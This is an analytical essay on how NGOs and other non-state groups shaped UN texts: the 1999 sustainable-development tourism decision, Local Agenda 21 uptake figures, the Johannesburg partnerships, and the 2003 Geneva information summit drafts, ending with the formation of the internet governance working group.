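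Simon Upton, New Zealand's environment minister, chaired the dialogue on tourism from 19 to 21 April 1999. In the UN Commission on Sustainable Development's *Chairman's summary of the multi-stakeholder dialogue on tourism* (1999), he recorded where the participants agreed and which proposals they endorsed. Ministers then held their own debate, and negotiation began on 26 April.

That afternoon Navid Hanif of Pakistan, who chaired the drafting group, read out only the February text. Outreach (1999), a daily NGO newsletter that UNED-UK co-published, reported that delegates were stunned. When the European Union asked for an explanation, Hanif replied that governments would have to propose anything they wanted to add from the dialogue. One NGO representative asked what the point had been, after months of preparation and the expense of flying delegations to New York.

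The newsletter's headline, "Who Stole the Dialogues?", overstates what happened. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (1999) listed the dialogue's outcome among the material the drafting group considered that day. Delegates therefore seem to have had the summary, but its contents were not in the text they were editing, so the groups still needed to find a government sponsor for each proposal.

The next day Upton sent a letter inviting delegations to consider points from the dialogue, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 27 April 1999* (1999). The European Union added a note of appreciation for the dialogue to the preamble. A new draft was ready by seven that evening, and Outreach said it reflected the dialogue better than the lunchtime draft. In its closing issue, Outreach credited governments and Major Groups with having "fought together" to restore the conclusions. The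 chair's letter was probably decisive, since it gave delegates a reason to reopen a text that the drafting group had begun without the dialogue.

### What reached the decision

The Commission adopted its decision on 30 April. The table shows how proposals made in the dialogue compare with Upton's summary and the final text, the UN Commission on Sustainable Development's *Decision 7/3. Tourism and sustainable development* (1999). None of these proposals appears in the February draft.

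| Proposal and main backer | Upton's summary | Adopted decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-flight videos about the passengers' destination (local authorities) | Endorsed | Governments should help to provide them and encourage airlines to show them |
| Music and art to promote sustainable tourism (trade unions) | Endorsed | Governments should welcome the plan and take part |
| Outside participation in a global code of ethics for tourism (NGOs) | Should be encouraged | The World Tourism Organization should consider it, "as appropriate" |
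| Working group on tourist money that leaves the local economy (NGOs) | Endorsed by several groups | UN officials and the World Tourism Organization should help to set one up |
| Plan to secure indigenous peoples' rights to land and water (NGOs) | A possible task for the working group | Absent |
| Plan for trade and investment rules that help local communities (NGOs) | Only a note that the World Trade Organization and Agenda 21 have different objectives | Absent |

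The airline videos are good evidence of influence because the idea is so specific that several foreign ministries are unlikely to have come up with it independently. It also went from the local authorities' proposal to the summary to the decision within eleven days. However, governments gave up nothing by agreeing to it.

The wording on the code of ethics is a closer match. On 28 April, Outreach complained that the new draft still did not ask the World Tourism Organization, an intergovernmental body, to "consider informed multi-stakeholder participation in the development, implementation and monitoring" of its code. Governments finished the text the next day, and the adopted version asks the organisation to "consider informed major groups' participation, as appropriate", in the same three activities. The NGOs' phrase must have reached the negotiators in some form, but the published reports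 do not name the delegation that proposed it. It may have been the United States. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that, during the dialogue, the United States supported the NGOs' recommendations and stressed the value of outside participation in guidelines.

There were political reasons for replacing "multi-stakeholder" with "major groups". In talks on a separate decision about companies' voluntary initiatives, the Group of 77 and China wanted to make the same change throughout the text, and China warned of "unwelcome participants", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 28 April 1999* (1999). Governments knew whom "major groups" covered, but almost anyone could claim to be a stakeholder.

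The proposal that led to the working group shrank at each stage. Alangui had asked for three groups, on money leaving local economies, indigenous rights, and trade and investment. Upton's summary combined them into one, kept the first two subjects and replaced the third with information and training for communities. It also suggested that the group report its first results in 2000. When negotiations opened, the NGOs asked for a trust fund to pay for the group. Governments left out indigenous rights, the reporting date and the fund. They also removed the description of the group as "multi-stakeholder", so the text no longer guaranteed non-state actors a seat, though it did require consultation with the Major Groups on setting up the group.

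The issue of trade dropped out of the text even faster. NGOs argued that a World Trade Organization agreement to open up services such as travel threatened local control over tourism. Upton agreed to record the conflict, according to the 21 April issue of Outreach. But the summary mentions only different "objectives", and the decision does not mention the World Trade Organization. Governments also kept the February wording on attracting foreign investment, although the NGOs had asked them to be more cautious about such investment.

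Only one of the four changes that Outreach was still requesting on 28 April clearly succeeded, the one on the code of ethics. The decision names no body to write international guidelines for tourism and contains no request for governments to include tourism in their national sustainable development strategies. The working group on lost tourist income partly addressed the NGOs' concern about foreign investment, but governments did not change the wording the NGOs had objected to.

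The text on guidelines moved away from what the dialogue had supported. The February draft had called for a full set that the UN could approve by 2002, and for consulting business, unions and local authorities on the content. In the dialogue there was "broad agreement" on the need for international guidelines for certification schemes, which award labels to responsible tourism businesses. The United States preferred to survey existing guidelines first and decide in 2002 whether new ones were needed. The final decision included the survey and a general request to work with the UN Environment Programme on "guiding principles", but no UN guidelines and no date. The dialogue may have given the United States an early chance to argue against a proposal that most other participants liked.

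Other similarities between the summary and the decision are weaker evidence of influence. Both condemn sexual exploitation, but delegations had already raised prostitution in February. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 19–30 April 1999* (1999) describes the final wording as a compromise, mediated by New Zealand, between developed countries and developing countries that feared bad publicity. Several groups also wanted action on labour standards. The Group of 77 warned that some of its members would have trouble with references to child labour and "core labor standards", and neither phrase is in the decision. Instead, governments called on the industry to meet or exceed "relevant national or international labour standards", without specifying which standards were relevant.

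The groups did influence the tourism decision, and the drafts show where. They succeeded mostly on education, consultation and further study, while proposals that might have affected land rights or trade rules did not survive. Agenda 21 followed the same pattern. The NGOs had also been seeking changes outside the dialogue, by circulating amendments since the February meeting.

Some groups could find a government sponsor much more easily than others. Outreach, a newsletter, surveyed delegations at the session and found that 60% of those from the North had NGO members, compared with 13% of those from the South. Governments blamed a lack of money, and some did not know that they were allowed to include NGOs. The survey was small and the newsletter had an interest in the issue, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

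### What the Consensus Building Institute concluded

The Consensus Building Institute (CBI), an American non-profit that specialises in mediation, evaluated all four dialogues from 1998 to 2001. Its researchers observed sessions, watched recordings of earlier ones, analysed written surveys, conducted 70 interviews and compared background papers with negotiating texts. They judged the dialogues by whether organisers and participants had achieved their goals, whether the process was legitimate and productive, and how fully governments recognised the groups' recommendations in summaries and later actions.

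This design was stronger than a survey of participants alone. The third test comes closest to measuring influence, but a government can recognise a recommendation in a summary without acting on it, as happened with indigenous land rights in 1999.

CBI named six conditions for an effective dialogue:

- representation and participation
- enough time
- the way organisers set the agenda
- facilitation
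- a link to decision-making
- follow-through

The tourism dialogue met some of these conditions better than others. Its chair, Upton, looked for practical proposals and turned them into a usable summary. The link between the dialogue and the decision was the weakest point, and it worked only after he wrote to the delegations. A procedure that depends on the chair stepping in this way is unreliable in a year when the chair has other priorities.

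The 1998 dialogue on industry led to a workshop in Toronto in March 1999 on voluntary environmental measures by companies, as Canada told the Commission. But when governments drafted a decision on the results, the Group of 77 and China wanted to delete the reference to the consultation and mention only the Secretary-General's report. Informal talks produced a compromise that recognised the "potential value" of involving Major Groups and other stakeholders.

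Before the Johannesburg summit, UNED Forum, which had co-published Outreach, proposed changes to the dialogues in *Suggestions for a CSD-10 decision on the multi-stakeholder dialogues* (2001). It wanted the UN to define how the dialogues fed into decisions, stop holding negotiations during them, and consult participants before finishing the chair's summary. It accepted that the dialogues gave civil society "voices, not votes". None of these modest requests would have obliged governments to answer a recommendation or explain why they had rejected it.

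After 2003 the Commission spread the Major Groups' contributions through its whole session, including expert panels and discussions with ministers. The United Nations presents this as fuller integration, and it did give the groups more occasions to speak. But it also made their contributions harder to trace in the final text, because their comments were scattered over two weeks instead of collected in a single list of endorsed proposals that could be compared with the decision.

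### What ICLEI counted

Major Groups could also carry out Agenda 21 without waiting for the Commission. The largest attempt was Local Agenda 21, Chapter 28's scheme for towns and cities. ICLEI, the association of local governments that had probably proposed the scheme, became its main promoter and also counted the results.

| ICLEI survey | Local governments | Countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | 1,812 | 64 |
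| 2002 | 6,416 | 113 |

Chapter 28 called for most localities to have a plan by 1996. ICLEI's own figures show that the world missed this target by a wide margin, though a few countries reached it later. All the municipalities in Sweden had adopted Local Agenda 21 by 2002, and in the United Kingdom more than 90% of local governments had, according to ICLEI's *Accelerating sustainable development* (2001).

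The scheme was concentrated in Europe. *Local Governments' Response to Agenda 21* (Alebon and Klinsky 2002), ICLEI's summary of the second survey, reported 5,292 cases there, 82% of the total. Germany alone had 2,042. There were 151 in all of Africa, 36 in Brazil, 25 in China and 14 in India. The figure of 113 countries is therefore accurate but misleading about how far the idea had spread, since many of those countries had only one or two cases.

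ICLEI defined a Local Agenda 21 as a long-term process in which a council works with residents and organisations to write and carry out a plan. In 1997 it excluded one-off consultations. The 2002 results suggest that many of the cases did not meet this demanding definition. Only 61% of the municipalities had produced an action plan, and only 73% involved a stakeholder group, which Alebon and Klinsky list as part of the process. Some councils had presumably just begun. The total of 6,416 is best read as the number of local governments that had taken up the scheme in some form, including many without a finished plan.

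ICLEI also learned about most of the 6,416 cases second-hand, through a questionnaire to associations of local governments and similar bodies, which returned 146 replies. A second questionnaire went to local governments themselves, which returned 633. Everything ICLEI reported about what happened inside the municipalities, including the figures of 61% and 73%, came from those 633 replies.

Those replies did not match the regional spread of the known cases. The Asia-Pacific region supplied 325 replies, just over half, although it had about a tenth of the cases. Europe had more than four-fifths of the cases but must have supplied fewer than half of the replies. Unless ICLEI adjusted for this, its worldwide percentages mainly describe councils in countries such as Australia, Japan and South Korea.

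The growth between the surveys is probably real but may be smaller than it looks. In 1997 ICLEI sent its local questionnaire to its own members (Rok and Kuhn 2012, *20 years of Local Agenda 21*). In 2002 it wrote to thousands of local governments and hundreds of associations, so it would have found some older cases it had missed in 1997.

ICLEI had an interest in reporting a high number. It prepared the local authorities' official paper for the Johannesburg preparations, which cited the uptake as evidence of local commitment and asked national governments to involve councils in their plans. It also submitted the survey to the UN, according to the catalogue entry for ICLEI's *Second local Agenda 21 survey* (2002). But the UN secretariat and a UN Development Programme scheme collaborated on the survey, which gives it some outside backing. ICLEI also published totals for every country, so researchers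 could check them against national records.

### Whether Local Agenda 21 improved the environment

Far less is known about environmental results. In a 2002 survey, local governments named waste reduction, public awareness, water quality and the appearance of their cities as the areas where Local Agenda 21 had made the most difference. These were the impressions of officials who had often run the projects, and the survey did not compare their towns with similar towns that had no such program. Sewage rules, national recycling laws or rising incomes could explain much of the improvement.

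Rok and Kuhn, who wrote for ICLEI, said that calculating the scheme's effect on the planet and on people's lives was beyond the scope of their study, "if such calculations are at all possible". They also doubted that counting was still useful, because cities had taken such different paths and many no longer used the name. They relied on interviews with experts recruited through ICLEI's network and UN-Habitat, the UN agency for cities. Such interviews are a reasonable way to collect experience, but not to find out whether the scheme worked.

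ICLEI did publish measured results for a separate programme, Cities for Climate Protection. Its 2001 paper reported that American members were avoiding 9.4 million tons of greenhouse gases a year and saving more than $70 million in energy and fuel, and that Australian members had cut 78,000 tons over two years. If these figures are right, the results were substantial, but ICLEI does not say how much the cities would have done anyway. The savings give a council good reason to install efficient lighting, for example, with or without Agenda 21.

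National support partly explains where Local Agenda 21s spread. The eighteen countries with national campaigns in 2002 accounted for 41% of them, and ICLEI stressed the connection and asked for more campaigns. But Germany, which had by far the most Local Agenda 21s, cannot have had what ICLEI counted as a national campaign, because the eight European countries that did had 2,011 between them, fewer than Germany alone.

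Chapter 28 gave councils a common name and a UN text to cite, but little money. Local governments in every region named a lack of funds as a main obstacle, and many complained of weak political support from national governments. Both problems were to be expected, since governments had accepted the chapter without dispute. Still, thousands of councils acted on it, and there is less evidence of action on many paragraphs that delegates negotiated through the night.

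### The Johannesburg partnerships

At Johannesburg in 2002, governments formally recognized voluntary partnerships as another way to carry out Agenda 21. Any combination of governments, companies, NGOs and UN bodies could announce a partnership and register it with the Commission's secretariat. Unlike the summit's negotiated plan, a partnership did not need every state's consent. The register eventually held more than 300 partnerships.

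Supporters argued that partnerships would bring in money and skills that governments lacked, while critics feared that governments would point to them as a substitute for their own commitments. The Commission heard evidence on both sides in a May 2010 debate, reported in the United Nations' *Delegates in Commission on Sustainable Development Hail Partnerships* (2010).

Amir Dossal, who headed the UN Office for Partnerships, argued that partnerships brought in added resources. He said that about $550 million of a $1 billion pledge by the American media owner Ted Turner had reached developing countries through partnerships. But Turner made the pledge in 1997, five years before the Johannesburg summit, so the summit did not prompt it. Another project, by Coca-Cola, the development organisation TechnoServe and the government of Haiti, aimed to train 25,000 mango farmers. The farmers may well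 have benefited, though Coca-Cola may also have had commercial reasons to invest in mango juice.

Partnerships did not necessarily take control away from governments. Maleye Diop, who managed a UN Development Programme partnership on local services, said the partners' roles depended on what governments wanted from them. A partnership on tourism had grown out of a working group of 18 countries with close UN involvement. More than 50 organisations, including UN bodies and development banks, had joined one on low-carbon transport. Its principles were not binding, and its members were responsible for carrying out the work. Heather Allen, one of its founders, said limited resources and complicated procedures prevented the UN from giving practical help.

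Speakers from the Major Groups assumed that many partnerships had failed. In explaining why, most stressed funding. Others said that governments coordinated poorly, or that partners offered what they had instead of what local people needed. The speakers also asked for better criteria for goals and timetables, and wanted partnerships to report to the Commission and accept its monitoring.

That last request weakens the supporters' case, because eight years after the summit participants were still asking for the basic information that would show whether a partnership had done what it promised. Some partnerships probably added resources, but nobody can assume the rest did. The critics' claim is also hard to prove, because it requires evidence that a government would have accepted a firmer commitment if no partnership had been on offer. They are right, though, that partnerships were not equivalent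 to negotiated commitments. A partnership could quietly lapse, while a negotiated commitment applies to every government that adopted it, and other states can raise it at the next review.

### Why governments replaced the Commission

In the afternoon of the same debate, delegates discussed why the Commission's decisions had so little effect. Luc Gnacadja, head of the secretariat of the UN convention on desertification, said the Commission's discussions produced less concrete direction and more repetition of general principles. The Commission also had weak links with the parts of the UN that ran programmes in developing countries. Thomas Forster, of a network on sustainable agriculture, saw plenty of local activity on Agenda 21, but the Commission's decisions did not connect with it.

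When Upton opened the 1999 session, he warned delegates that ministers would lose interest if the Commission did not produce something of substance. The Commission's negotiations ended without an agreed decision in 2007, when energy was on the agenda, and again in 2011. At Rio+20 in 2012, governments agreed to replace it with a High-level Political Forum, and the Commission held its last session in 2013.

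These complaints were mostly about what governments and UN agencies did with the Commission's decisions, and rarely about the Major Groups. The United Nations described the Commission's access for them as "generous" and said it was at the forefront of experimentation. The rules seem to have been generous by UN standards, but not every group could use them. In 1999, fewer than 25 youth delegates attended a session alongside more than 500 NGOs, according to an article by two youth representatives in Outreach. In 2010, a speaker for indigenous peoples described their attendance as "almost like 0 per cent" and asked for travel funds.

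Gnacadja wondered how far the UN's plans for its work in individual countries took account of the Commission's decisions. If they did not, even a group that could afford to come and spent months getting a paragraph into a decision had won a recommendation that the UN's own country offices might never use.

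## What civil society changed at the Geneva information summit, 2002–2003

UN officials promised outside groups more at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) than the Commission on Sustainable Development had given them. Tunisia had proposed the summit in 1998 at a conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, and delegates approved it without debate. The UN accepted both willing hosts, so governments met in Geneva in December 2003 and again in Tunis in November 2005. In Geneva they adopted a Declaration of Principles and a Plan of Action.

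The ITU led the preparations. The summit's secretariat wrote in 2002 that the summit should be "the scene of a new world dialogue", and the organisers asked civil society and business to help draft the texts. At WSIS, "civil society" meant campaign groups, unions, academics and other non-commercial organisations, while companies had a separate channel. The summit's logo was a flower with four petals, representing governments, international organisations, business and civil society. According to *The Impact of Participation* (Dany, 2006), the organisers promoted this inclusive approach even more strongly once they could see that the summit would achieve little of substance.

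### Who got in

The written rules were much the same as at other UN summits. Accredited groups could attend public meetings and speak if the chair invited them, but they had no right to enter the working groups where governments settled the wording. States could also delay or overturn an accreditation. China and Pakistan objected to any non-state presence in the formal sessions. *Whose Summit?* (Souter, 2007) reports that arguments over representation took up much of the first preparatory meeting, in July 2002.

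In practice, governments increasingly let observers into the working groups from July 2003, when delegates met in Paris between the main sessions. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a communications scholar whom Dany cites, thought they did so because diplomats were overwhelmed by technical detail that some observers could explain. But governments could withdraw this access just as easily. In September the working group on internet governance let observers speak for five minutes at the start, then shut them out after some began reporting from the room over the internet. Diplomats who disagreed with the exclusion briefed the observers outside.

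Civil society made up 3,425 of the 8,866 registered participants at Geneva, or 39%, up from 24% at the first preparatory meeting. Governments made up 42% and business 6%. These numbers were not unusual for a UN summit, since more than 8,000 people had represented the Major Groups at Johannesburg a year earlier. Most of the civil society participants came from Europe, and only a third were women. Souter adds that few mainstream development or human rights organisations took part in any stage of the process, so most participants already specialised in information technology.

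The organisers put nearly all documents online, but groups often had little time to respond. In October 2003 Sally Burch, who coordinated civil society's drafting, said it was "almost impossible" to organise a reaction to a new draft by the deadline. The draft was available in English and French but not in Spanish, which made it even harder for Latin American groups to comment.

### Fifteen drafts and three issues

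To find out whether this access had led to influence, Dany traced the main requests in 111 civil society documents through 15 versions of the summit texts, from February to December 2003. Dany also looked at the positions of key governments and interviewed civil society representatives who had lobbied on the issues. Dany called a change toward a request an "adjustment", but did not count adjustments on minor points as real success.

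Dany chose internet governance, intellectual property and communication rights because they were among the most contested issues and civil society groups had written a lot about them. This choice probably makes the groups look weaker than they were across the whole summit. Souter found that specialist campaigners, notably on child protection, were very effective at getting their concerns into the texts.

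### Internet governance and paragraph 49

ICANN, a Californian non-profit, managed the internet's domain names and addresses under an agreement with the US Department of Commerce. The United States and the European Union wanted to reform ICANN but keep it in charge. China, Brazil and South Africa preferred an intergovernmental body such as the ITU. Civil society groups mostly accepted a reformed ICANN, but they mainly wanted decentralised management that involved every kind of stakeholder and gave civil society a stronger role.

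In October 2003 civil society's drafting group commented on five options for coordinating international internet issues. The group said it was "unacceptable" that none of them mentioned civil society, and that it would prefer the first, coordination "between governments and other interested parties". The complaint had no immediate effect, as all five options were still in the draft of 14 November. That day the group restated its demands in "Essential Benchmarks". Four weeks later governments adopted paragraph 49 of the Declaration, which Dany cites as an example of an adjustment.

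| Subject | Draft of 14 November | Civil society's request | Final paragraph 49 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governments | Policy authority "should be the sovereign right of countries" | A role "no greater than that of any other stakeholder group" | Policy authority "is the sovereign right of States" |
| Business | An important role, with "at the technical level" in brackets | Recognition of the whole non-government sector | An important role in "the technical and economic fields" |
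| Civil society | Not named | "An explicit stronger role" | An important role, "especially at community level" |
| Coordination | Five alternatives | The first of the five | Management "should involve all stakeholders" |

Civil society got a line of its own, which it had asked for and which was missing from the November draft, but its request may not be why the line was added. The line closely follows the formula that governments were already using for business, so a drafter giving each category its own entry could have written it without reading the benchmarks. Civil society had also withdrawn from the drafting after the November meeting, so someone else had to add the line, and Dany does not identify a delegation that did.

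The groups also lost on their more ambitious request, that governments have no greater role than anyone else. Governments claimed policy authority for themselves and changed the wording from "should be" to "is". The phrase "especially at community level" further limited what governments had conceded to civil society.

Governments could not agree on who should run the internet, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group that would include business and civil society and report before the Tunis summit. The decision also suited civil society, but Dany attributes it mainly to the deadlock between two blocs led by the United States and China, and found no causal link between civil society's arguments and the outcome. By a simple count of satisfied requests, civil society did better on internet governance than on the other two issues, even though the case that it influenced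 the outcome is weak.

### Free software and open access

Civil society was divided over intellectual property. Most groups wanted to change copyright and patent rules in favour of users. Publishers and authors' unions defended the existing rules. Indigenous organisations wanted special protection for traditional knowledge, because they feared companies would exploit it if it became freely available.

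On 5 November Adama Samassékou, who chaired the preparations, issued an unofficial draft that called the protection of intellectual property "essential" and asked for the balance between owners and users in existing agreements to be kept. A civil society working group had asked for the whole passage to be deleted, arguing that it served only the industry that held the rights. In the final Declaration, governments called both protecting intellectual property and sharing knowledge "important", and dropped the reference to existing agreements. Dany counts these changes as moves toward civil society's position. But most developing countries also wanted freer access to knowledge and could have pressed for the changes themselves.

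Campaigners for free and open-source software, which anyone may use and alter, did well at first. The March 2003 draft said that open-source software "should be used more broadly", and by August the Plan of Action included a "Programmers without Frontiers" initiative. These commitments disappeared in November. The final texts treat free software as one option alongside commercial products and include only a commitment to raise awareness of the choices. The groups did influence the terminology. They had objected to "software applications" and wanted "software paradigm", and governments settled on "software models". But the Plan of Action contains "freedom of choice", a phrase civil society had explicitly rejected.

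The best evidence of influence in Dany's study concerns open access, which means making scientific research free to read. A civil society working group on scientific information lobbied for it in Paris, with support from Australia and Fiji, and the idea entered the July draft. In August, negotiators copied the group's sentence on sharing papers through peer-to-peer technology, which lets computers exchange files directly. The sentence covered work by "scientific authors who have waived their right to payment". The November draft omitted the sentence, but it returned just before the summit, and governments adopted the August wording with only the word "personal" removed.

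As with the 1999 proposal for airline videos, the wording is too specific to be a likely coincidence, and Dany identifies both the group that wrote it and two governments that supported its cause. So although most of the detailed proposals on intellectual property disappeared, at least one, which cost governments nothing, survived almost intact. The August draft had also included a worldwide portal to open-access journals, paid for by the UN, but in the final Plan governments agreed only to "encourage initiatives" of this kind. They never accepted the group's request for funding for the journals.

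Part of the open-access text may have been deleted by mistake. Francis Muguet, who chaired the working group, reported that a diplomat saw a paragraph circled in red and mistook the mark for an instruction to request its deletion. Muguet was not a neutral observer, but if his story is true, that deletion is not evidence that governments opposed open access.

### The right to communicate

Jean d'Arcy introduced the idea of a "right to communicate" in 1969. It became part of a bitter dispute in UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, over the flow of news between rich and poor countries. Some groups at WSIS wanted a new human right that would include access to the means of communication. Article 19, a free-expression organisation, preferred to use the term for a set of existing rights. The International Publishers Association opposed the idea and warned that a poorly defined right could conflict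 with freedom of expression.

Governments from Western Asia included the phrase "right to communicate" in a regional declaration in February 2003, so civil society was not alone in raising it. Later that month the drafters of the summit Declaration reduced the right to "a basic human need", and in March they weakened it again. In July Brazil proposed recognising it as a fundamental human right, as many civil society groups wanted. Later drafts omitted the proposal, and the adopted Declaration does not mention a right to communicate.

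In September the drafters added a sentence describing communication as "a basic human need" on which every society is built. Dany traces the sentence to civil society. The Civil Society Coordination Group had made almost the same argument a year earlier and had used the phrase "a basic human need" in its *Civil Society Statement to Prepcom 2* (2003). Governments kept the sentence in the final Declaration but did not grant the right that the groups had used this argument to support.

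ALAI's *WSIS*, a statement from a Latin American news agency, points out that civil society's declaration contains the same sentence. But that declaration dates from December, three months after the sentence entered the official draft, so the match alone does not show who wrote it first. The 2002 statement is better evidence. Governments also took the words "Everyone, everywhere should have the opportunity to participate" from Brazil's proposal and put them directly after the sentences on communication.

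Many campaigners were unhappy with the draft containing the new sentence. Speaking for civil society, Primo (2003), in *3rd Prepcom for UN Summit on Information Society*, told delegates that the draft offered a future of "uniformity, technocracy and bargaining" and hardly mentioned the poor. In December, Burch (2003), in *WSIS*, was more positive, telling the summit that civil society's vision of a people-centred society had "found an echo" in the official Declaration.

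### Why some requests survived

Dany concluded that civil society's participation had led only to minor changes and proposed three hypotheses for further research:

1. The power and interests of states matter more than arguments, even where the text moves toward civil society's position.
2. Civil society gets more of what it wants on issues where its members agree.
3. Governments respond more to civil society early in a negotiation than near the end.

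The first hypothesis has the most support. Brazil could add a right to communicate to the draft, but one sponsor was not enough to keep it there. On internet governance, civil society groups' success depended on a deadlock they had not caused.

The evidence that unity mattered is weaker. Dany notes that civil society was fairly united on internet governance and got much of what it wanted, but attributes this mainly to the conflict between states. Dany also reports that civil society was unanimous in promoting free software, yet lost most of its early gains on that issue. Unity probably makes a request easier for delegates to understand and support, but these three issues don't show that it makes much difference.

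The third fits free software and communication rights, where proposals entered the drafts by the summer and disappeared in the autumn. It doesn't fit internet governance, where civil society gained ground over time, as Dany acknowledges, and some of the changes on intellectual property also came in the last five weeks. The early gains may not have been worth much, because drafters were still collecting proposals in the first half of 2003 and governments could leave a paragraph in a long working text without intending to adopt it. Governments didn't have to agree on every sentence until the autumn.

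*Global governance and NGO participation* (Dany 2013) extended the analysis to the Tunis summit and to a fourth issue, finance. It puts more weight on the structure of UN negotiations, which makes it easy for states to exclude NGOs from the crucial meetings and neglect their most important demands. Dany goes further in *Ambivalenzen der Partizipation* and argues that the new opportunities to participate hindered the groups' influence.

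The structural explanation fits the closed sessions of September 2003. It explains less well why the sentence on sharing scientific papers survived and the right to communicate did not, because the same rules applied to both. The burden each would have placed on governments explains that difference better. The claim that participation can be a hindrance is plausible, since groups that join an official process must spend time on its procedures. Souter found that participants in civil society's daily meetings during the preparations spent much of their time on administrative and political questions, though the smaller caucuses did more substantive work.

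### What participants told Souter

The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil society organisations that took part in the summit, commissioned *Whose Summit?* to examine how developing countries and civil society had fared. Souter observed the process for four years, interviewed forty key participants in detail and drew on case studies of Bangladesh, Ecuador, Ethiopia, India and Kenya. The interviews cover informal lobbying that Dany's documents could miss. They also rely on people's accounts of their own success, but Souter still concluded that APC and its allies had spent a great deal of money and staff time for limited policy gains.

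Souter found that civil society had more effect on the Declaration than on the Plan of Action, because governments effectively excluded it from negotiating the Plan. The sentence on peer-to-peer sharing was an exception. Lobbying mattered much more than formal speeches, during which delegates often read or answered emails. A lobbyist who knew the subject and had earned a delegate's trust could get wording into the negotiation.

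Civil society groups also helped defend existing commitments, which is easy to overlook when comparing drafts. A few governments, notably China's, tried to omit or limit references to human rights. In the WSIS PrepCom's (2003) unofficial draft of 5 November, a reference to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was still in brackets. The groups worked with the European Union to protect this language, and the final texts include it, with qualifications about national circumstances. The European Union had its own reasons for defending human rights, so the groups may have contributed little to the result.

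The governments most willing to work with civil society did not always share its aims. Senegal's president proposed a Digital Solidarity Fund to pay for information technology in poor countries, and civil society broadly supported it. Donor governments opposed the fund but were generally more open to NGOs, while some important developing countries wanted to keep NGOs out. Civil society groups therefore found it easier to get governments to sponsor language on rights than language on transferring money.

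Developing countries took a larger part in WSIS than in permanent bodies such as the World Trade Organization, but mainly a few of the bigger ones gained influence. Because the ITU ran the summit, most governments left their preparations to communications ministries, and few delegations included development specialists. In India the telecommunications department at first consulted only other departments and business. Ecuador held workshops with civil society, but the consultation stopped for a year after Geneva.

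Kenya was the only one of the five countries where Souter saw signs of lasting change in how governments made policy. Civil society groups there had formed a WSIS caucus, and in October 2004 they joined with companies to create the Kenya ICT Action Network, which later influenced national technology policy. The summit contributed to this by giving Kenyan organisations a reason to work together, not through the wording agreed in Geneva.

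### Whether the lasting gain was procedural

Many participants see the way governments negotiated as the main achievement of WSIS. GISWatch's *Cornerstone, Achilles heel or "fake news"?* describes the summit as a "political marker" that set a new level, at least in theory, for NGO participation in later negotiations. In the Declaration, governments wrote that building an information society required new forms of partnership with business, civil society and international organisations. Souter expected this language to make later attempts to exclude non-state actors more contentious.

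This argument has some force, because diplomats often cite earlier agreements when arguing over the rules for a new meeting. But governments had widened access mostly by relaxing the rules in practice, and without a new written right to attend, delegates at the next meeting could apply the old rules. Cammaerts and Carpentier (2005), in *The unbearable lightness of full participation in a global context*, accept that WSIS increased civil society's access and consultation, but argue that power was too unequal for this to count as "participation". That seems a fair description of Geneva, where governments could still remove inconvenient observers from a room.

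### Why civil society wrote its own declaration

By mid-November 2003, civil society groups had decided that they would not get enough from the official documents, so they stopped contributing to the drafts and worked on their own text. The WSIS Civil Society Plenary unanimously adopted this text, *Shaping Information Societies for Human Needs* (2003), on 8 December, two days before the summit opened. According to APCNews (2003), it built on the Essential Benchmarks that governments had received in November, and the groups planned to use those benchmarks to judge the official results.

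Participants gave different reasons for issuing the declaration. Dany describes it as a sign of disapproval, and *Through the looking glass* reports that many activists felt frustrated and betrayed after Geneva because talk of "full" participation had raised their expectations. But GISWatch's *Shaping information societies for human needs*, a retrospective twenty years later, calls the declaration a complement to the official document, meant to feed into later UN discussions and public debate. Al Alegre, who convened the Asian groups, told IPS that they had come "to carve our own space". These motives are compatible, since a group can reject a text and still hope to influence the next one.

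By writing its own declaration, civil society no longer needed government sponsors, but its members still had to compromise with each other. A September draft treated the right to communicate as a distinct human right. The final version presented communication rights mainly as a collection of existing rights, together with access to the means of communication. This was closer to Article 19's position.

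The summit's organisers allowed the groups to present their declaration at the final session and posted it on the official website, which GISWatch describes as a first for a UN conference. No government had to negotiate it or act on it, but it recorded what civil society wanted on the issue that governments had postponed. The groups wanted authority over the root servers, which direct computers to the right domain names, to pass to "a global multistakeholder entity" once the internet could be kept stable and well managed.

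## How a mixed working group shaped the Tunis Agenda, 2004–2005

In Geneva, governments had postponed a dispute over who controlled the root zone file, the master list that directs computers to every top-level domain, such as .com or .uk. ICANN managed the list, but the US Department of Commerce had to authorise any change to it, and no other government had such a power. Even the London Internet Exchange, which wanted the department to keep its role, accepted that other governments had reason to worry about seeming to need American permission to change who ran their own national domains (WSIS Executive Secretariat, *Compilation of Comments Received on the Report of the Working Group*, 2005).

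Markus Kummer, a Swiss diplomat who mediated on the issue before the Geneva summit, described the deadlock in a book from the United Nations ICT Task Force (2005). Neither side would explain what "public policy" meant when applied to the internet, and governments had shut the professionals who ran the system out of the talks. A working group suited both sides because supporters of private-sector leadership wanted those professionals in the next round, while those who wanted governments to run the internet together sought a UN role. The group was asked to define internet governance, identify the policy issues, clarify who was responsible for what and make "proposals for action, as appropriate" before the Tunis summit in November 2005.

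### Forty members and a deadline

Not every government liked this plan. At a preparatory meeting in Tunisia in June 2004, some expected the group to work much like the summit negotiations, and others wanted a full intergovernmental meeting instead. Civil society's Internet Governance Caucus asked for fair representation and for an open meeting before the group was formed. Kummer, by then head of the group's secretariat, organised open consultations in Geneva that September. The caucus's request may not have led to these consultations, because the Geneva mandate already called for an open process.

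In November the Secretary-General announced the forty members of the Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG), with the UN adviser Nitin Desai as chair. They served in a personal capacity and as equals. The Report of the Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) lists among them officials from Cuba, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia, the vice-chairman of ICANN's board, a policy manager from the International Chamber of Commerce and Karen Banks of the civil society network APC. No US government official was on the list, so the group could agree without the consent of the government with the most to lose.

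The members described how the internet worked and who did what before making recommendations. Desai recalled that agreeing on the facts was often enough to resolve differences about what should change. In February 2005 the group began posting working papers on 21 issues, which drew comments from seven governments and 43 other organisations and individuals. Anyone could speak on the same terms as a government at the open consultations the group held alongside each of its four meetings.

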